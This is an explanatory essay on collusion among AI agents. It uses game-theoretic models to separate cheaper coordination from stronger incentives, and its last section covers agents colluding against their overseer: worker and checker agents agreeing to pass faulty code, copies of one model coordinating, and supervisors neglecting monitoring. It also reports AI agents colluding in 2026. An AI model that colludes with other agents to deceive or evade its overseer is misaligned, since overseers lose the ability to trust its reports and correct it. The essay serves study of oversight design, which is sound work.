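# Coordination costs and cooperation incentives as causes of collusion among AI agents

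## What is the difference between cheaper coordination and a stronger incentive to cooperate?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, usually on behalf of a person or a company. Such agents increasingly work alongside one another, setting prices in the same market, dividing up a programming job or checking one another's output. People want them to cooperate on some of these tasks and to compete or monitor one another on others. Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms a party they should serve, compete for or answer to. Two pricing programs that together keep petrol prices high harm the drivers they should compete for. Two agents that agree to approve each other's faulty code harm their overseer, the person or institution that assigns, checks or scores their work.

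*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Older definitions, written for firms, usually add that the cooperation is secret. Secrecy is a poor test for AI agents because they can work against an overseer openly. The OpenAI agents that colluded in 2026 rarely tried to hide from people. Economists also distinguish explicit collusion, which the parties arrange through messages, from tacit collusion, which they sustain by watching and responding to each other's actions.

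Agents that did not collude before may start because acting together has become easier or because they gain more from it. Coordination costs are what it takes to find partners, exchange messages, agree on a plan and check whether the others follow it. Cooperation incentives are how much an agent gains from joint action compared with acting alone, cheating its partners or being caught.

Suppose four neighbours drive separately to the same office park. One of them sets up a group chat, and within a week they share a car. Petrol prices and the length of the drive haven't changed, so a shared ride is worth as much to each of them as before, but it is now easier to arrange. Suppose instead that there is no chat, and the city starts charging a toll on cars with a single occupant. Finding each other and agreeing on a departure time is as hard as before, but the neighbours now gain more from sharing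 a car. Someone counting cars at the office would see the same change in both cases. Anyone who wanted to reverse it would need to know the cause, because closing a group chat wouldn't remove the incentive created by a toll.

### Two small games

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, makes the difference precise. A game lists the players, the actions each can take, and the payoffs, which are numbers for how good each combination of actions is for each player. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses two classic examples.

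In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they hunt together, but either can catch a hare alone. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Each player in this game already has an incentive to cooperate if the other hunts stag, because joining in earns 1 and hunting hare earns 0. But hunting hare is also the best reply to a partner who hunts hare. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are therefore Nash equilibria, combinations in which neither player gains by switching alone, and the players can get stuck in the worse one. If a player thinks the other will hunt stag with probability q, hunting stag has an expected payoff of q − 1.2(1 − q), or 2.2q − 1.2. This exceeds the certain 0 from hunting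 hare only when q is above 6/11, about 0.55. Two players who each put q at 0.5 will therefore both hunt hare, although both would prefer to hunt stag together.

A free message can fix this. If one player announces "stag" and the other believes it, the listener's best reply is stag, which makes stag the speaker's best choice too. Game theorists call such an announcement self-committing. It raises q from a half to near 1 without changing any of the payoffs in the table.

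The prisoner's dilemma looks similar on the page and behaves quite differently.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Let q now be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is worth q − 0.5(1 − q), or 1.5q − 0.5. Defecting is worth 1.5q, which is 0.5 more whatever the value of q. A player should therefore defect even when certain that the other will cooperate. A promise can at most raise q to 1, and defecting then still earns 1.5, compared with 1 for cooperating. A player who intends to defect also has every reason to make the promise. This is why Dafoe and colleagues hold that no improvement in understanding or communication would help in a single round of this game.

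Changing the payoffs can make cooperation the better choice. If a fine takes 0.6 off whatever a defector earns, cooperating becomes better by 0.1 at every value of q, even if the players never communicate. Repeated play can also strengthen the incentive to cooperate. In a repeated game, the same players play round after round, so each can respond to what the other did earlier. A player who defects then risks losing the partner's cooperation in later rounds, which can be enough to sustain cooperation if the future matters enough to the players.

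Price-fixing has the same structure as the second game. Both sellers do well if both charge a high price, but each does even better by undercutting the other. "Cooperate" in that table means keeping the price high, which benefits the sellers and harms their customers, so the incentive to undercut protects the customers.

### How far talk can go

Messages like these are cheap talk, meaning that sending them doesn't reduce the sender's payoff and they bind nobody. They work in the stag hunt in the table because a hare hunter earns 0 whatever the other player does, and so gains nothing by misleading anyone. Suppose instead that a hare hunter earns 0.5 when the other player hunts stag, perhaps because that leaves more hares to catch. Stag is still the best reply to stag, but a player who plans to hunt hare would now also say "stag", because they earn more if the other player hunts stag.

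The game theorists Joseph Farrell and Robert Aumann disagreed about whether a listener should believe a self-committing statement. According to *Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007), Farrell thought such a statement deserves belief, while Aumann thought it must also be self-signalling, meaning that the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true. If an agreement to hunt stag is not self-signalling, it "conveys no information about what the players will do," as Aumann put it in a passage quoted in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998). Cheap talk may therefore achieve nothing even between players who would both gain from cooperating.

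Talk is even less effective when firms disagree over who gets what. Farrell (1987) modelled firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one of them. Talk made it less likely that more than one would enter, but could not rule this out once their interests conflicted even slightly. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, therefore reject two assumptions they say economists habitually make: that talk leads to efficient results, and that nobody should believe it.

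In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich had people in a laboratory play the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way. In some versions players could send messages, and in others they could see what their partner had done in the previous round. Messages had more effect than observation where the payoffs gave players reason to believe them, and less where they didn't. Neither changes the payoffs, so both count as cheaper coordination, and an experiment in which messages have little effect has tested only one part of coordination costs.

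### The sorting rule

A change in coordination costs leaves the payoff of every joint outcome the same, while a change in cooperation incentives alters the payoffs or the weight an agent gives them. An outcome's payoff here is what each agent gets once everyone has acted, not counting the effort of arranging it. If payoffs included that effort, any reduction in coordination costs would also count as a stronger incentive to cooperate, because saving effort makes cooperation more profitable overall.

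By this rule, a faster message channel and a directory of which other agents are running both lower coordination costs. A bonus for the group's score is an incentive. So is a side payment, which is anything of value that one colluder gives another to secure its help, even if the two need messages to arrange it. Greater patience is also an incentive, because it raises the weight an agent gives to later rounds. A commitment that makes cheating impossible is an incentive too, because it removes the outcome in which the cheat gets 1.5.

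Observing that agents cooperate is not enough to tell whether easier coordination or a stronger incentive caused it. If the lone hunter's loss in the original stag hunt is cut from 1.2 to 0.3, the probability of the other hunter joining that makes the stag worth hunting falls from 0.55 to 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. A hunter who puts that probability at 0.5 now goes for the stag without any communication. A message would have produced the same behaviour. To tell the two causes apart, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other constant.

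That is easier to do with reinforcement learning agents than with language-model agents. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number that its designers' software assigns after each action. Its payoffs are written in the code, so anyone with access can check whether they changed. A language-model agent is a text-generating model of the kind behind chatbots, together with instructions and software tools that let it act. An experimenter can tell it how much profit each price will bring, but cannot simply look up how much weight it gives to profit compared with, say, an instruction to be honest. A message from another agent could shift that weight, for example by appealing to loyalty, so a new communication channel could also change the incentives.

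### Where the distinction comes from

The idea that dealing with others has its own costs goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist if people can simply trade with one another. Coase (1988), in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, repeats a list of what a market transaction involves: finding out whom to deal with, telling them the terms, bargaining, drawing up a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. Carl Dahlman grouped these transaction costs under search and information, bargaining and decision, and policing and enforcement. Apart from the written contract, the list fits colluding agents well. Only enforcement involves both coordination costs and incentives, since watching a partner is a coordination cost but punishing one changes payoffs.

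Thomas Schelling, another economist, showed how small coordination costs can be. In *Thomas Schelling*, an interview with Steelman, he recalled getting separated from a friend in San Antonio on a drive across the United States, after a police officer made the car move on. The three travellers then spent an afternoon silently working out where they would meet if it happened again in another city. All three chose the main post office. Each had left his mother a list of cities where he would collect his mail, and this shared history let them agree without communicating. Schelling called such an obvious meeting place a focal point. AI agents may have unusually many focal points because, as Hammond and colleagues suggest, systems built from the same underlying model may find it easier to reason about one another.

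George Stigler brought the problem of policing into the study of cartels in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), which notes that collusion "like most things in this world is not free." Any member of a price-fixing agreement gains by secretly undercutting it, so the others need a way to detect cheating. If a rival hears of a secret discount to any one customer with probability p, it hears of at least one among n such customers with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Even if p is only 0.01, a seller who secretly cuts the price for 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of being discovered, and one who does so for 1,000 customers is almost certain to be. Stigler concluded that cartels should hold better against many small buyers than against a few large ones. They should also do well against governments that open sealed bids in public, because every bidder then sees who undercut the agreement.

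Stigler's analysis also contains the hardest case for the sorting rule. Opening bids in public doesn't change the profit from any combination of bids, so under the rule it lowers coordination costs. Yet it works by making cheating less attractive. Stigler calculated how much extra business a cheating seller could take from a rival before the rival inferred the cheating. With two sellers and 95 per cent of buyers normally returning, the cheating seller could gain 6.9 per cent of average sales if there were 20 buyers and 1.5 per cent if there were 400. Stigler also treated these figures as measures of the incentive to cheat.

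The rule still places detection by partners under coordination costs, because it changes what the partners know. This convention is slightly awkward, but it lets one classify a change by looking at the payoffs, without guessing at the agents' calculations. Detection by an overseer counts as a change in incentives, because a likelier penalty from outside the group lowers the value of the joint action to the colluders. A cartel's own scheme for taking back the gains of members who exceed their quotas also changes payoffs, but it supports the agreement by making secret price-cutting unprofitable. Stigler thought it the ideal method of enforcement where the cartel can inspect output cheaply and reliably.

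In AI research, Dafoe and colleagues made a related distinction by taking agents' preferences as given and asking which abilities help agents cooperate. They name understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Only understanding and communication fall wholly under coordination costs. Commitments can work through penalties, and institutions can change the payoffs, so "cooperative capability" covers more than lower coordination costs. Dafoe and colleagues also note that the same abilities can be harmful, as when students share answers in an exam or firms coordinate their prices.

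Hammond and colleagues distinguish failures among AI agents by the agents' objectives and by whether cooperation is desirable. When cooperation is desirable, agents with the same objective can fail through miscoordination, and agents with partly different objectives can fail through conflict. When cooperation is undesirable, the failure is collusion, which can occur even among agents with the same objective if that objective is bad for the people they work for. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. They do not expect the same of collusion, which may get worse as agents become more capable, because the agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome people want.

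## How do the two causes combine in a model of collusion?

Agents that collude must first reach an agreement and then resist the temptation to break it. Easier coordination and stronger incentives affect these two steps differently, as a small model shows. Two identical agents, such as sellers, interact over repeated rounds. In each round, an agent earns N if both compete, C if both collude and D if it cheats while its partner colludes. As in the prisoner's dilemma, D is larger than C and C is larger than N. N is the payoff at the competitive benchmark, the prices that result when each seller does best for itself in a single round.

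The model has three remaining parameters. The discount factor d, also called patience, is the weight an agent puts on the next round relative to this one, and it lies between 0 and 1. Monitoring precision r is the probability that a partner notices cheating. The coordination cost k is the payoff each agent gives up, once, to find the other and agree on a plan.

### When collusion lasts

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) derive how patient sellers must be to collude. Their sellers follow a grim trigger strategy, in which they charge the collusive price until someone detects cheating and then compete forever. A seller that sticks to the agreement earns a profit of C each period. If it values each period's profit at d times the previous period's, its total is C + dC + d²C + … = C/(1 − d).

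A seller that cheats earns D in the current round. With probability r the partner notices, and both earn N in every later round. With probability 1 − r nobody notices, and both go on earning C. The expected total from cheating is therefore

D + [d/(1 − d)] × [rN + (1 − r)C].

Sticking to the agreement is at least as good if C/(1 − d) is no smaller than this. Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and collecting terms gives

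d × r × (C − N) ≥ (1 − d) × (D − C).

On the right is the extra profit from cheating now, and on the left is the profit that punishment would take away later, scaled by the chance of being caught. Solving for d gives the lasting condition:

d ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + r(C − N)).

A seller that plans to cheat every round until caught faces the same condition, so the formula covers persistent cheats as well.

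Both sellers have to meet this condition, and the r that restrains each seller is how precisely its rival can see its prices. If only one seller can see its rival's prices, that seller is free to cheat because its rival can't see it do so. Keppo and colleagues set up this situation with language models, and prices did fall.

The model omits a good deal, including false alarms and any price other than the collusive and competitive ones, but it does show that a higher target price can make collusion harder to sustain. Suppose a seller charging p sells 10 − 2p + p′ units when its rival charges p′, and each unit costs 1 to make. Competition leads to a price of 4 and a profit of 18 each. If the sellers collude at a price of 5, each earns 20, while a seller that cheats by charging 4 earns 21, so they need a discount factor of at least 1/3. At 5.5, the price that maximises their joint profit, each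 earns 20.25 but a cheat earns 22.5, and the required discount factor rises to 1/2. (If a cheat could choose any price, it would earn slightly more, and the required discount factor would be 0.53.) The higher target price raises C, but it raises D faster. To strengthen the incentive to collude, an experiment should therefore raise the payoff from joint action while holding the payoff from cheating fixed.

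### When collusion starts

The sellers in that model charge the collusive price from the first round, so how they came to agree on it never arises. Agents that have to reach an agreement pay k first. Collusion then adds C − N to each agent's payoff in every round, which is worth (C − N)/(1 − d) in total. This gives the starting condition:

(C − N)/(1 − d) ≥ k.

The coordination cost k appears only in this condition, while C and d appear in both. Cutting k to zero therefore can't sustain an agreement that its members would break at once. A stronger incentive to cooperate can help meet both conditions, because it makes cheating less tempting and the agreement worth more trouble to arrange.

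This asymmetry depends on k being a one-time cost. If the agents had to incur a cost m in every round to renew their plan, colluding would be worth only C − m, and punishment would take away less. Lower coordination costs would then help collusion last as well as start.

### A worked example

Let N be 6 and D be 14 throughout.

| Patience d | Colluding payoff C | Cost of agreeing k | Monitoring r | Patience needed | Total gain from colluding | Collusion? |
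|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 15 | 1 | 0.50 | 6.7 | No |
| 0.4 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 6.7 | No, each would cheat |
| 0.4 | 12 | 15 | 1 | 0.25 | 10 | No, not worth arranging |
| 0.4 | 12 | 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 10 | 15 | 1 | 0.50 | 10 | No, not worth arranging |
| 0.6 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 12 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.53 | 10 | No, each would cheat |

Both conditions fail in the first row. Giving the agents an easier way to agree cuts k from 15 to 5, which makes an agreement worth its cost. But with C at 10, the agreement lasts only if the agents' patience is at least 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5, and it is 0.4. Raising C to 12 instead lowers the patience needed to 2/(2 + 6), or 0.25, so the agreement would last, but its total gain of 6/0.6, or 10, is less than the cost of 15. Only the two changes together produce collusion, so someone who saw only the second change would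 attribute the collusion to it, whichever change it was.

More patient agents, with d at 0.6 and C still at 10, would keep to an agreement if they had one, and only the coordination cost of 15 prevents them from reaching one. Cutting that cost to 5 is enough for them to collude. This requires no change in their rewards, so an investigator looking for such a change would not find one.

A large enough incentive can also produce collusion on its own. In the first row, patience alone would be enough once d reached about 0.73, where the total gain of 4/(1 − d) covers the cost of 15. Raising C alone would take a much larger change. C would have to reach 15, which is more than an agent earns by cheating, so there would be no temptation to cheat.

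### Why monitoring is the boundary case

In the last row of the table, the payoffs C, N and D and the value of k are the same as in the successful case, but collusion fails because each partner notices cheating only 30 per cent of the time. This raises the patience needed from 0.25 to 2/(2 + 0.3 × 6), or about 0.53. With d at 0.4, collusion lasts only if monitoring precision is at least 0.5.

Under the sorting rule, poorer monitoring counts as a higher coordination cost, even though it works by making cheating more attractive. The two causes are hard to separate here because the chance of detection, r, appears in the formula only multiplied by C − N, the amount that punishment takes away. Halving either one therefore has the same effect on the patience needed for collusion.

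The starting condition does distinguish them. If r is halved to 0.5 in the successful case, the patience needed is 0.4 and the total gain from colluding is still 10. If r instead stays at 1 and N rises from 6 to 9, so that collusion adds only 3 per round, the patience needed is again 0.4, but the total gain drops to 5. Agents facing an agreement cost of 7 would collude in the first situation but not in the second.

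Better monitoring also has a limit, because r can't exceed 1. With d at 0.4 and C at 10, r would have to be 1.5 to prevent cheating. If the payoffs favour cheating strongly enough, agents will cheat even when they can see everything their partners do.

### Doubt about the partner

Both conditions take for granted that each agent expects the other to collude. Suppose instead that an agent puts the probability of this at q, and thinks the other will otherwise compete in every round. It now matters what an agent earns in a round when it colludes alone. Call this S and let it be 2. With d at 0.4, C at 12 and perfect monitoring, an agent's total payoff over the whole game is:

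| | Other colludes until cheated | Other always competes |
|---|---|---|
| **Collude until cheated** | 20 | 6 |
| **Always compete** | 18 | 10 |

The 18, for example, is 14 from cheating in the first round plus 4, the present value of earning 6 in each later round. The table is a stag hunt, because each agent's best reply is to match its partner, whether the partner colludes or competes. Meeting the lasting condition turns the prisoner's dilemma into this stag hunt. If C were 10, the condition would not be met, because the top-left number would be 16.7, less than the 18 from cheating, and the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

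In this stag hunt, colluding is worthwhile only if 20q + 6(1 − q) is at least 18q + 10(1 − q), so q must be at least 2/3. More generally, q must be at least (N − S)/(N − S + G), where G is how much more an agent earns by colluding with a colluding partner than by cheating on it, which is 20 − 18 = 2 here. As in the one-round stag hunt, a believable message raises q, while better payoffs lower the q required. More patience also lowers the q required.

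People's behaviour fits this account fairly well. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which a random draw after each round decided whether the game continued. The chance of another round serves as the discount factor. A player earned 50 points for defecting against a cooperator, 25 if both defected and 12 for cooperating with a defector. The players could not send messages. Each played at least 23 games, and partners changed between games.

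| Chance of another round | Payoff from mutual cooperation | Belief in the partner needed | Cooperated in first rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | Never enough | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.72 | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.38 | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.81 | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.16 | 85% |

Cooperation could last in five of the six treatments but became the norm in perhaps two. Patience exceeds the minimum by more in the third row (0.5 against 0.08) than in the fifth (0.75 against 0.40), yet players cooperated much less in the third. The belief needed for cooperation predicts this order correctly.

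The pattern holds beyond this experiment. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) surveys 157,170 choices from 15 papers. In players' seventh game, 14 per cent cooperated in the first round when cooperation could not be sustained, compared with 49 per cent when it could. About half the players therefore didn't try to cooperate even when cooperation was sustainable, although economists often assume that players will reach the best outcome they can sustain. Experience also shifted players' expectations. A player whose previous partner had opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to open that way with the next one. *Coordination and Cooperation* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2025) reports that people who choose stag in the stag hunt are also more likely to cooperate in repeated games.

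Doubt about whether everyone will collude grows with the size of the group. If a plan needs everyone, and each partner independently colludes with probability 0.8, the probability of success with one partner is above the 2/3 threshold. With two partners, the probability that both collude is 0.64, just below the threshold. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) tested this extension of the calculation on groups of people. They found that it predicted how much people cooperated once a game was under way, but not their opening choices.

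Boczoń and colleagues also let some groups chat before playing. In one game, chat raised the share of players who opened by cooperating from under 1 per cent to 95 per cent, and 80 per cent were cooperating in later play. This is a larger effect than Aumann's argument about self-signalling would lead us to expect, because a player who plans to compete earns more if the others believe a promise to cooperate. But chat had no effect when they lowered the discount factor until cooperation was only barely sustainable. Talk can remove doubt about a partner's intentions, but it increases cooperation only when the incentive to cooperate is strong enough.

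All this evidence comes from people. Two copies of the same language model may be much less uncertain about each other than two students are. If so, they would need fewer messages to collude.

### Is computing power what holds collusion back?

Maymin (2026), in *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP*, argues that firms compete because they lack the computing power to detect cheating. This explanation relies almost entirely on coordination costs, and on only one part of them. The title refers to an open question in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that fast. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

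In Maymin's market, demand shifts from period to period in ways no firm observes directly. When a firm's sales drop, a rival may have broken the agreement or demand may have changed. Maymin shows that telling these apart is at least as hard as the hardest problems in NP, by building a market in which the answer would also solve a standard logic puzzle. If P equals NP, firms can solve the problem, and sufficiently patient ones can collude. Otherwise, cheating goes undetected and collusion fails. In the terms above, r drops to 0 and the patience needed rises to 1, which no agent has. In this model, AI would cause collusion by making detection feasible, and markets would move from competition through intermittent price wars to stable high prices.

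A problem can be hard in general even if only some cases of it are hard. To prove that markets are competitive if P ≠ NP, Maymin therefore also assumes that no fast method does noticeably better than guessing on the cases that arise in the actual market. Maymin acknowledges that this assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, the condition in the paper's title, and argues that it holds in nearly all markets, but part of that argument is a conjecture. So even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that any particular market is safe from collusion.

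A more basic problem is that Maymin's firms can see one another's prices. In the market built for the proof, the firms agree to charge the same price whatever the state of demand, so each can see whether a rival has undercut it. They don't need to do the hard part, which is finding a state of demand that explains everyone's sales. The argument is stronger where discounts are secret, which is the situation Stigler had in mind.

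Detection does not have to be exact. Maymin proves that patient firms can sustain partial collusion with any method that is right more than half the time, and concedes that the hardness result gives no protection if approximate detection is enough. The lasting condition allows even less reliable detection. With C at 12, agents with a discount factor of 0.77 could collude even if a partner noticed only one act of cheating in ten. That figure overstates how easily they could collude, because it assumes no false alarms, which a noisy market would certainly produce. Maymin also allows that firms in simple markets might need only a rule such as matching the leader's price, which requires hardly any computation.

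The laboratory games are stronger evidence against computing power as the main obstacle. The students in the 2011 experiment saw every move their partners made and had nothing difficult to calculate, yet cooperation still ranged from 10 to 85 per cent. Larger groups of language-model sellers had trouble colluding, and Keppo and colleagues likewise attribute this to the sellers' uncertainty about one another rather than to limits on computation. They infer this from the models' written reasoning, however, which may not reflect what drove the prices. A narrower version of Maymin's argument is still quite plausible. Where prices are hidden and demand is noisy, better data analysis raises r, which can push a market into collusion if the incentive is already there.

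### An experiment that separates the causes

To find out which cause is at work in a given group of agents, an experimenter can vary coordination costs and cooperation incentives independently and compare the results across four conditions. Some groups get a communication channel and others don't. Within each half, some groups get a higher payoff from joint action and others keep the original payoff.

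Suppose the channel cuts k from 15 to 5 and the higher payoff raises C from 10 to 12, with N, D and r as in the first row of the worked example. In the model, the same experiment then gives five different results, depending on how patient the agents are.

| Patience d | Neither change | Channel only | Higher payoff only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No collusion | No collusion | No collusion | No collusion |
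| 0.4 | No collusion | No collusion | No collusion | Collusion |
| 0.55 | No collusion | Collusion | No collusion | Collusion |
| 0.65 | No collusion | Collusion | Collusion | Collusion |
| 0.75 | Collusion | Collusion | Collusion | Collusion |

If collusion appears only when both the channel and the higher payoff are present, each is necessary, so removing either will end it. If collusion depends on the channel but not the payoff, the agents already had enough reason to collude and coordination was the obstacle, so closing the channel should work. If either the channel or the higher payoff is enough by itself, closing the channel will achieve nothing while the higher payoff remains. In a sixth pattern, collusion depends on the payoff but not the channel. This happens when agreeing was already easy, for instance when patience is 0.4 and the channel only cuts k from 5 to 1. These agents can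 coordinate without the channel, so the remedy has to change what they gain from colluding.

Collusion in all four conditions is the hardest result to interpret, because both causes may already have been strong enough before the experimenter changed anything, or neither may be responsible. Setting C equal to N would help distinguish these explanations, since joint action then brings no gain. Agents that still charged high prices would be doing so for some other reason, such as following an instruction or imitating examples from their training.

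In *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, Andres (2024) ran a version of this design with 132 students in Potsdam. In half the conditions, pairs could chat freely for a minute before each repeated prisoner's dilemma. S, the payoff for cooperating with someone who defects, was either 70 or 0. Mutual cooperation always paid 90, mutual defection 80, and defecting against a cooperator 100. The chance of another round was 0.75.

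| Cooperated in first rounds | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperating alone pays 0** | 22% | 78% |
| **Cooperating alone pays 70** | 51% | 97% |

Each change increased cooperation even without the other. Chat added 56 percentage points when being cheated was costly and 46 when it wasn't, while the better payoff added 29 points without chat and 19 with it. Andres also asked players how likely their partner was to cooperate. In the final game, where being cheated was costly, the average answer was 16 per cent without chat and 69 per cent with it, so chat greatly reduced players' doubt about their partners but didn't remove it.

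Cooperation could last in all four of these conditions because it required a discount factor of only 0.5. The experiment therefore measured how chat and a smaller penalty for misplaced trust affect players who already have enough incentive to cooperate. Testing whether chat can replace a missing incentive would require including payoffs at which cooperation cannot last. The model predicts that chat will have no effect at those payoffs. Boczoń and colleagues found that the effect of chat vanished close to that point, which suggests the same.

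## What changes when the party harmed is the agents' own overseer?

Pricing agents that collude usually benefit their owners at buyers' expense. Agents can also collude against the party that set their task, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. In that case, the harmed party has far more control over the payoffs than buyers do.

| | Pricing agents that harm buyers | Agents that harm their overseer |
|---|---|---|
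| **Who sets the payoffs?** | The market, through demand and costs | The overseer, through scores, rewards and instructions |
| **Who can change them?** | A competition authority, through fines; the owners could too, but they profit from the collusion | The overseer, often at once |
| **Do the agents share one reward?** | Rarely, since each seller earns its own profit | Often, as when a team gets a single score |
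| **Are they copies of one model?** | Only if rival firms happen to use the same one | Often, since one company may run many copies |

Unlike buyers, an overseer can make collusion less profitable without going to court. But sellers' temptation to undercut each other protects buyers, and an overseer has no such protection. A worker and a checker that collude to pass bad code have no customers to take from each other. Either one can cheat on the other only by telling the overseer, which benefits it only if the overseer rewards the report. If an honest report earns nothing extra, D is no higher than C in the earlier model, and even agents with no patience will keep to their agreement.

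The overseer can also control only what it can see. If the score depends on the checker's report, a worker and checker that agree on what it will say can choose their own payoff.

A shared reward also removes the need to agree on how to split the gains, which sellers must do when they collude on a high price. Agents with a single team score have nothing to divide and need no side payments. Under the sorting rule, the shared reward counts as an incentive. Removing it is awkward because it also gives the agents a reason to help each other with honest work.

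*AGIs as collectives* argues that even developers who train a single general-purpose system will have strong reasons to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learn. Collusion among copies is harder to classify because they may find each other easy to predict, which lowers coordination costs, and may also want the same things, which gives them an incentive to cooperate.

### Paying a supervisor to tell the truth

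Economists have studied collusion against an overseer since Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), which models an organisation with three levels. The principal at the top, such as the owner of a firm, wants work done but can't see how difficult it is. The agent at the bottom, called the worker here to avoid confusion with AI agents, does know. A supervisor between them sometimes finds evidence of the difficulty, and can hide this evidence but can't forge it. If the job was easy, the worker gains by passing it off as hard, and will pay the supervisor to report finding nothing.

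Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, applied this structure to a regulated firm, the agency that inspects it and the US Congress. A firm with low costs earns extra profit as long as Congress doesn't know that its costs are low. That profit is the firm's stake in the agency's silence. Call it S (a letter that earlier stood for the payoff from colluding alone). Side payments lose value on the way, so the firm gives up 1 + L dollars for every dollar's worth that the agency receives. The most it can deliver is therefore S/(1 + L). Congress can prevent the deal by making evidence worth at least that much more to the agency than an empty report:

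bonus for evidence ≥ S / (1 + L).

The discount for lost value comes from this later paper. In Tirole's original model, side payments lose no value (L = 0). Congress pays the bonus on top of the agency's normal income, and only when the agency shows that the firm's costs are low, because a high-cost firm has nothing to hide. If one inspection in ten produces such evidence, a bonus of 50 costs an average of 5 per inspection.

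| Stake S | Loss rate L | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 80 |
| 160 | 1 | 80 |

Suppose an overseer pays a bonus of 50 and honest reports stop coming. Side payments may have become more efficient, or the worker's stake in staying silent may have grown. Either change would raise the bonus needed to 80, and the overseer can't tell from the reports alone which happened. Cutting the stake by a fixed 60 would distinguish them, because the bonus needed would then be 32 if payments had become more efficient and 50 if the stake had grown. Halving the stake wouldn't, because the bonus needed would fall to 40 in both cases.

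Raising the bonus is expensive, so Congress in this model also cuts the stake, which is the profit a low-cost firm could make by posing as a high-cost one. It does this by giving a high-cost firm weaker incentives to economise, which makes that firm less efficient even though nobody pays a bribe. Laffont and Tirole therefore describe visible attempts at capture as the tip of an iceberg, with the rules that organisations adopt to prevent collusion as the hidden part. By the same logic, an overseer of AI agents may see no collusion and still lose a lot of efficiency by preventing it.

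### What makes side payments inefficient?

L combines coordination costs with incentives to collude, so L and S don't separate the two. Laffont and Tirole include in L the cost of organising a group, the risk of legal sanctions, officials' preference for money over dinners of equal value, and officials' concern for public service. By the sorting rule, only the cost of organising is a coordination cost. The others change what the colluders get from the deal, or how much they value it. A fall in L from 1 to 0.25 could therefore mean that agents have found an easier way to reach one another, or that they have less to fear from the overseer.

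Laffont and Tirole also mention a version that isolates the cost of organising. If each of n members spends a fixed amount f on collecting the funds, a group with a stake of S can deliver S − nf. Five workers who each spend 10 can turn a stake of 100 into a payment of 50, the same as with a loss rate of L = 1. With a stake of 40, they can deliver nothing, whereas a loss rate of 1 would still let them deliver 20. If organising is the main obstacle, colluders should therefore ignore small opportunities and take large ones. The fixed amount f works like the cost k of reaching an agreement in the earlier model.

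AI agents may not need money to reward each other. A worker could give a lenient checker computing time, help on a later task, or a lenient check in return. Trading lenient checks might lose very little value in the exchange, although nobody has measured this loss for AI agents.

Later economists tried to explain the loss instead of assuming it. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000), by Laffont and David Martimort, studies colluders who don't fully know each other's circumstances. A side deal then has to give each of them a reason to be truthful with the other, which limits what they can agree on. When their private information is related, a principal can catch a lie by comparing their reports, but colluders can weaken this check by agreeing on what to report. People who compare the answers of several AI systems rely on a similar check. *A Theory of Supervision with Endogenous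 Transaction Costs* also derives the cost of side deals from its model. If that cost depends on the stake, a change in S can also change L, which makes the two causes even harder to separate.

A supervisor can also help the worker by not monitoring at all. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added to Tirole's model a deal in which the worker pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. They found that the principal can ignore this possibility if monitoring is likely to produce information with little effort. Where monitoring takes a lot of effort, a supervisor has a reason to slack even without a bribe. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) gives an AI supervisor the same kind of incentive. The supervisor sees the team more clearly the more effort it puts into monitoring, and the designer has to make that effort worthwhile for it. A supervisor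 that reports nothing may therefore be saving effort, without any agreement with the workers.

Collusion also weakens the case for dealing with each subordinate separately. When subordinates can't make side deals, a principal who contracts with each of them directly does at least as well as one who delegates management of the others to a subordinate. But Mookherjee (2006) reports in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* that collusion typically widens the range of circumstances in which delegation does as well as any other arrangement.

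### Promises without a court

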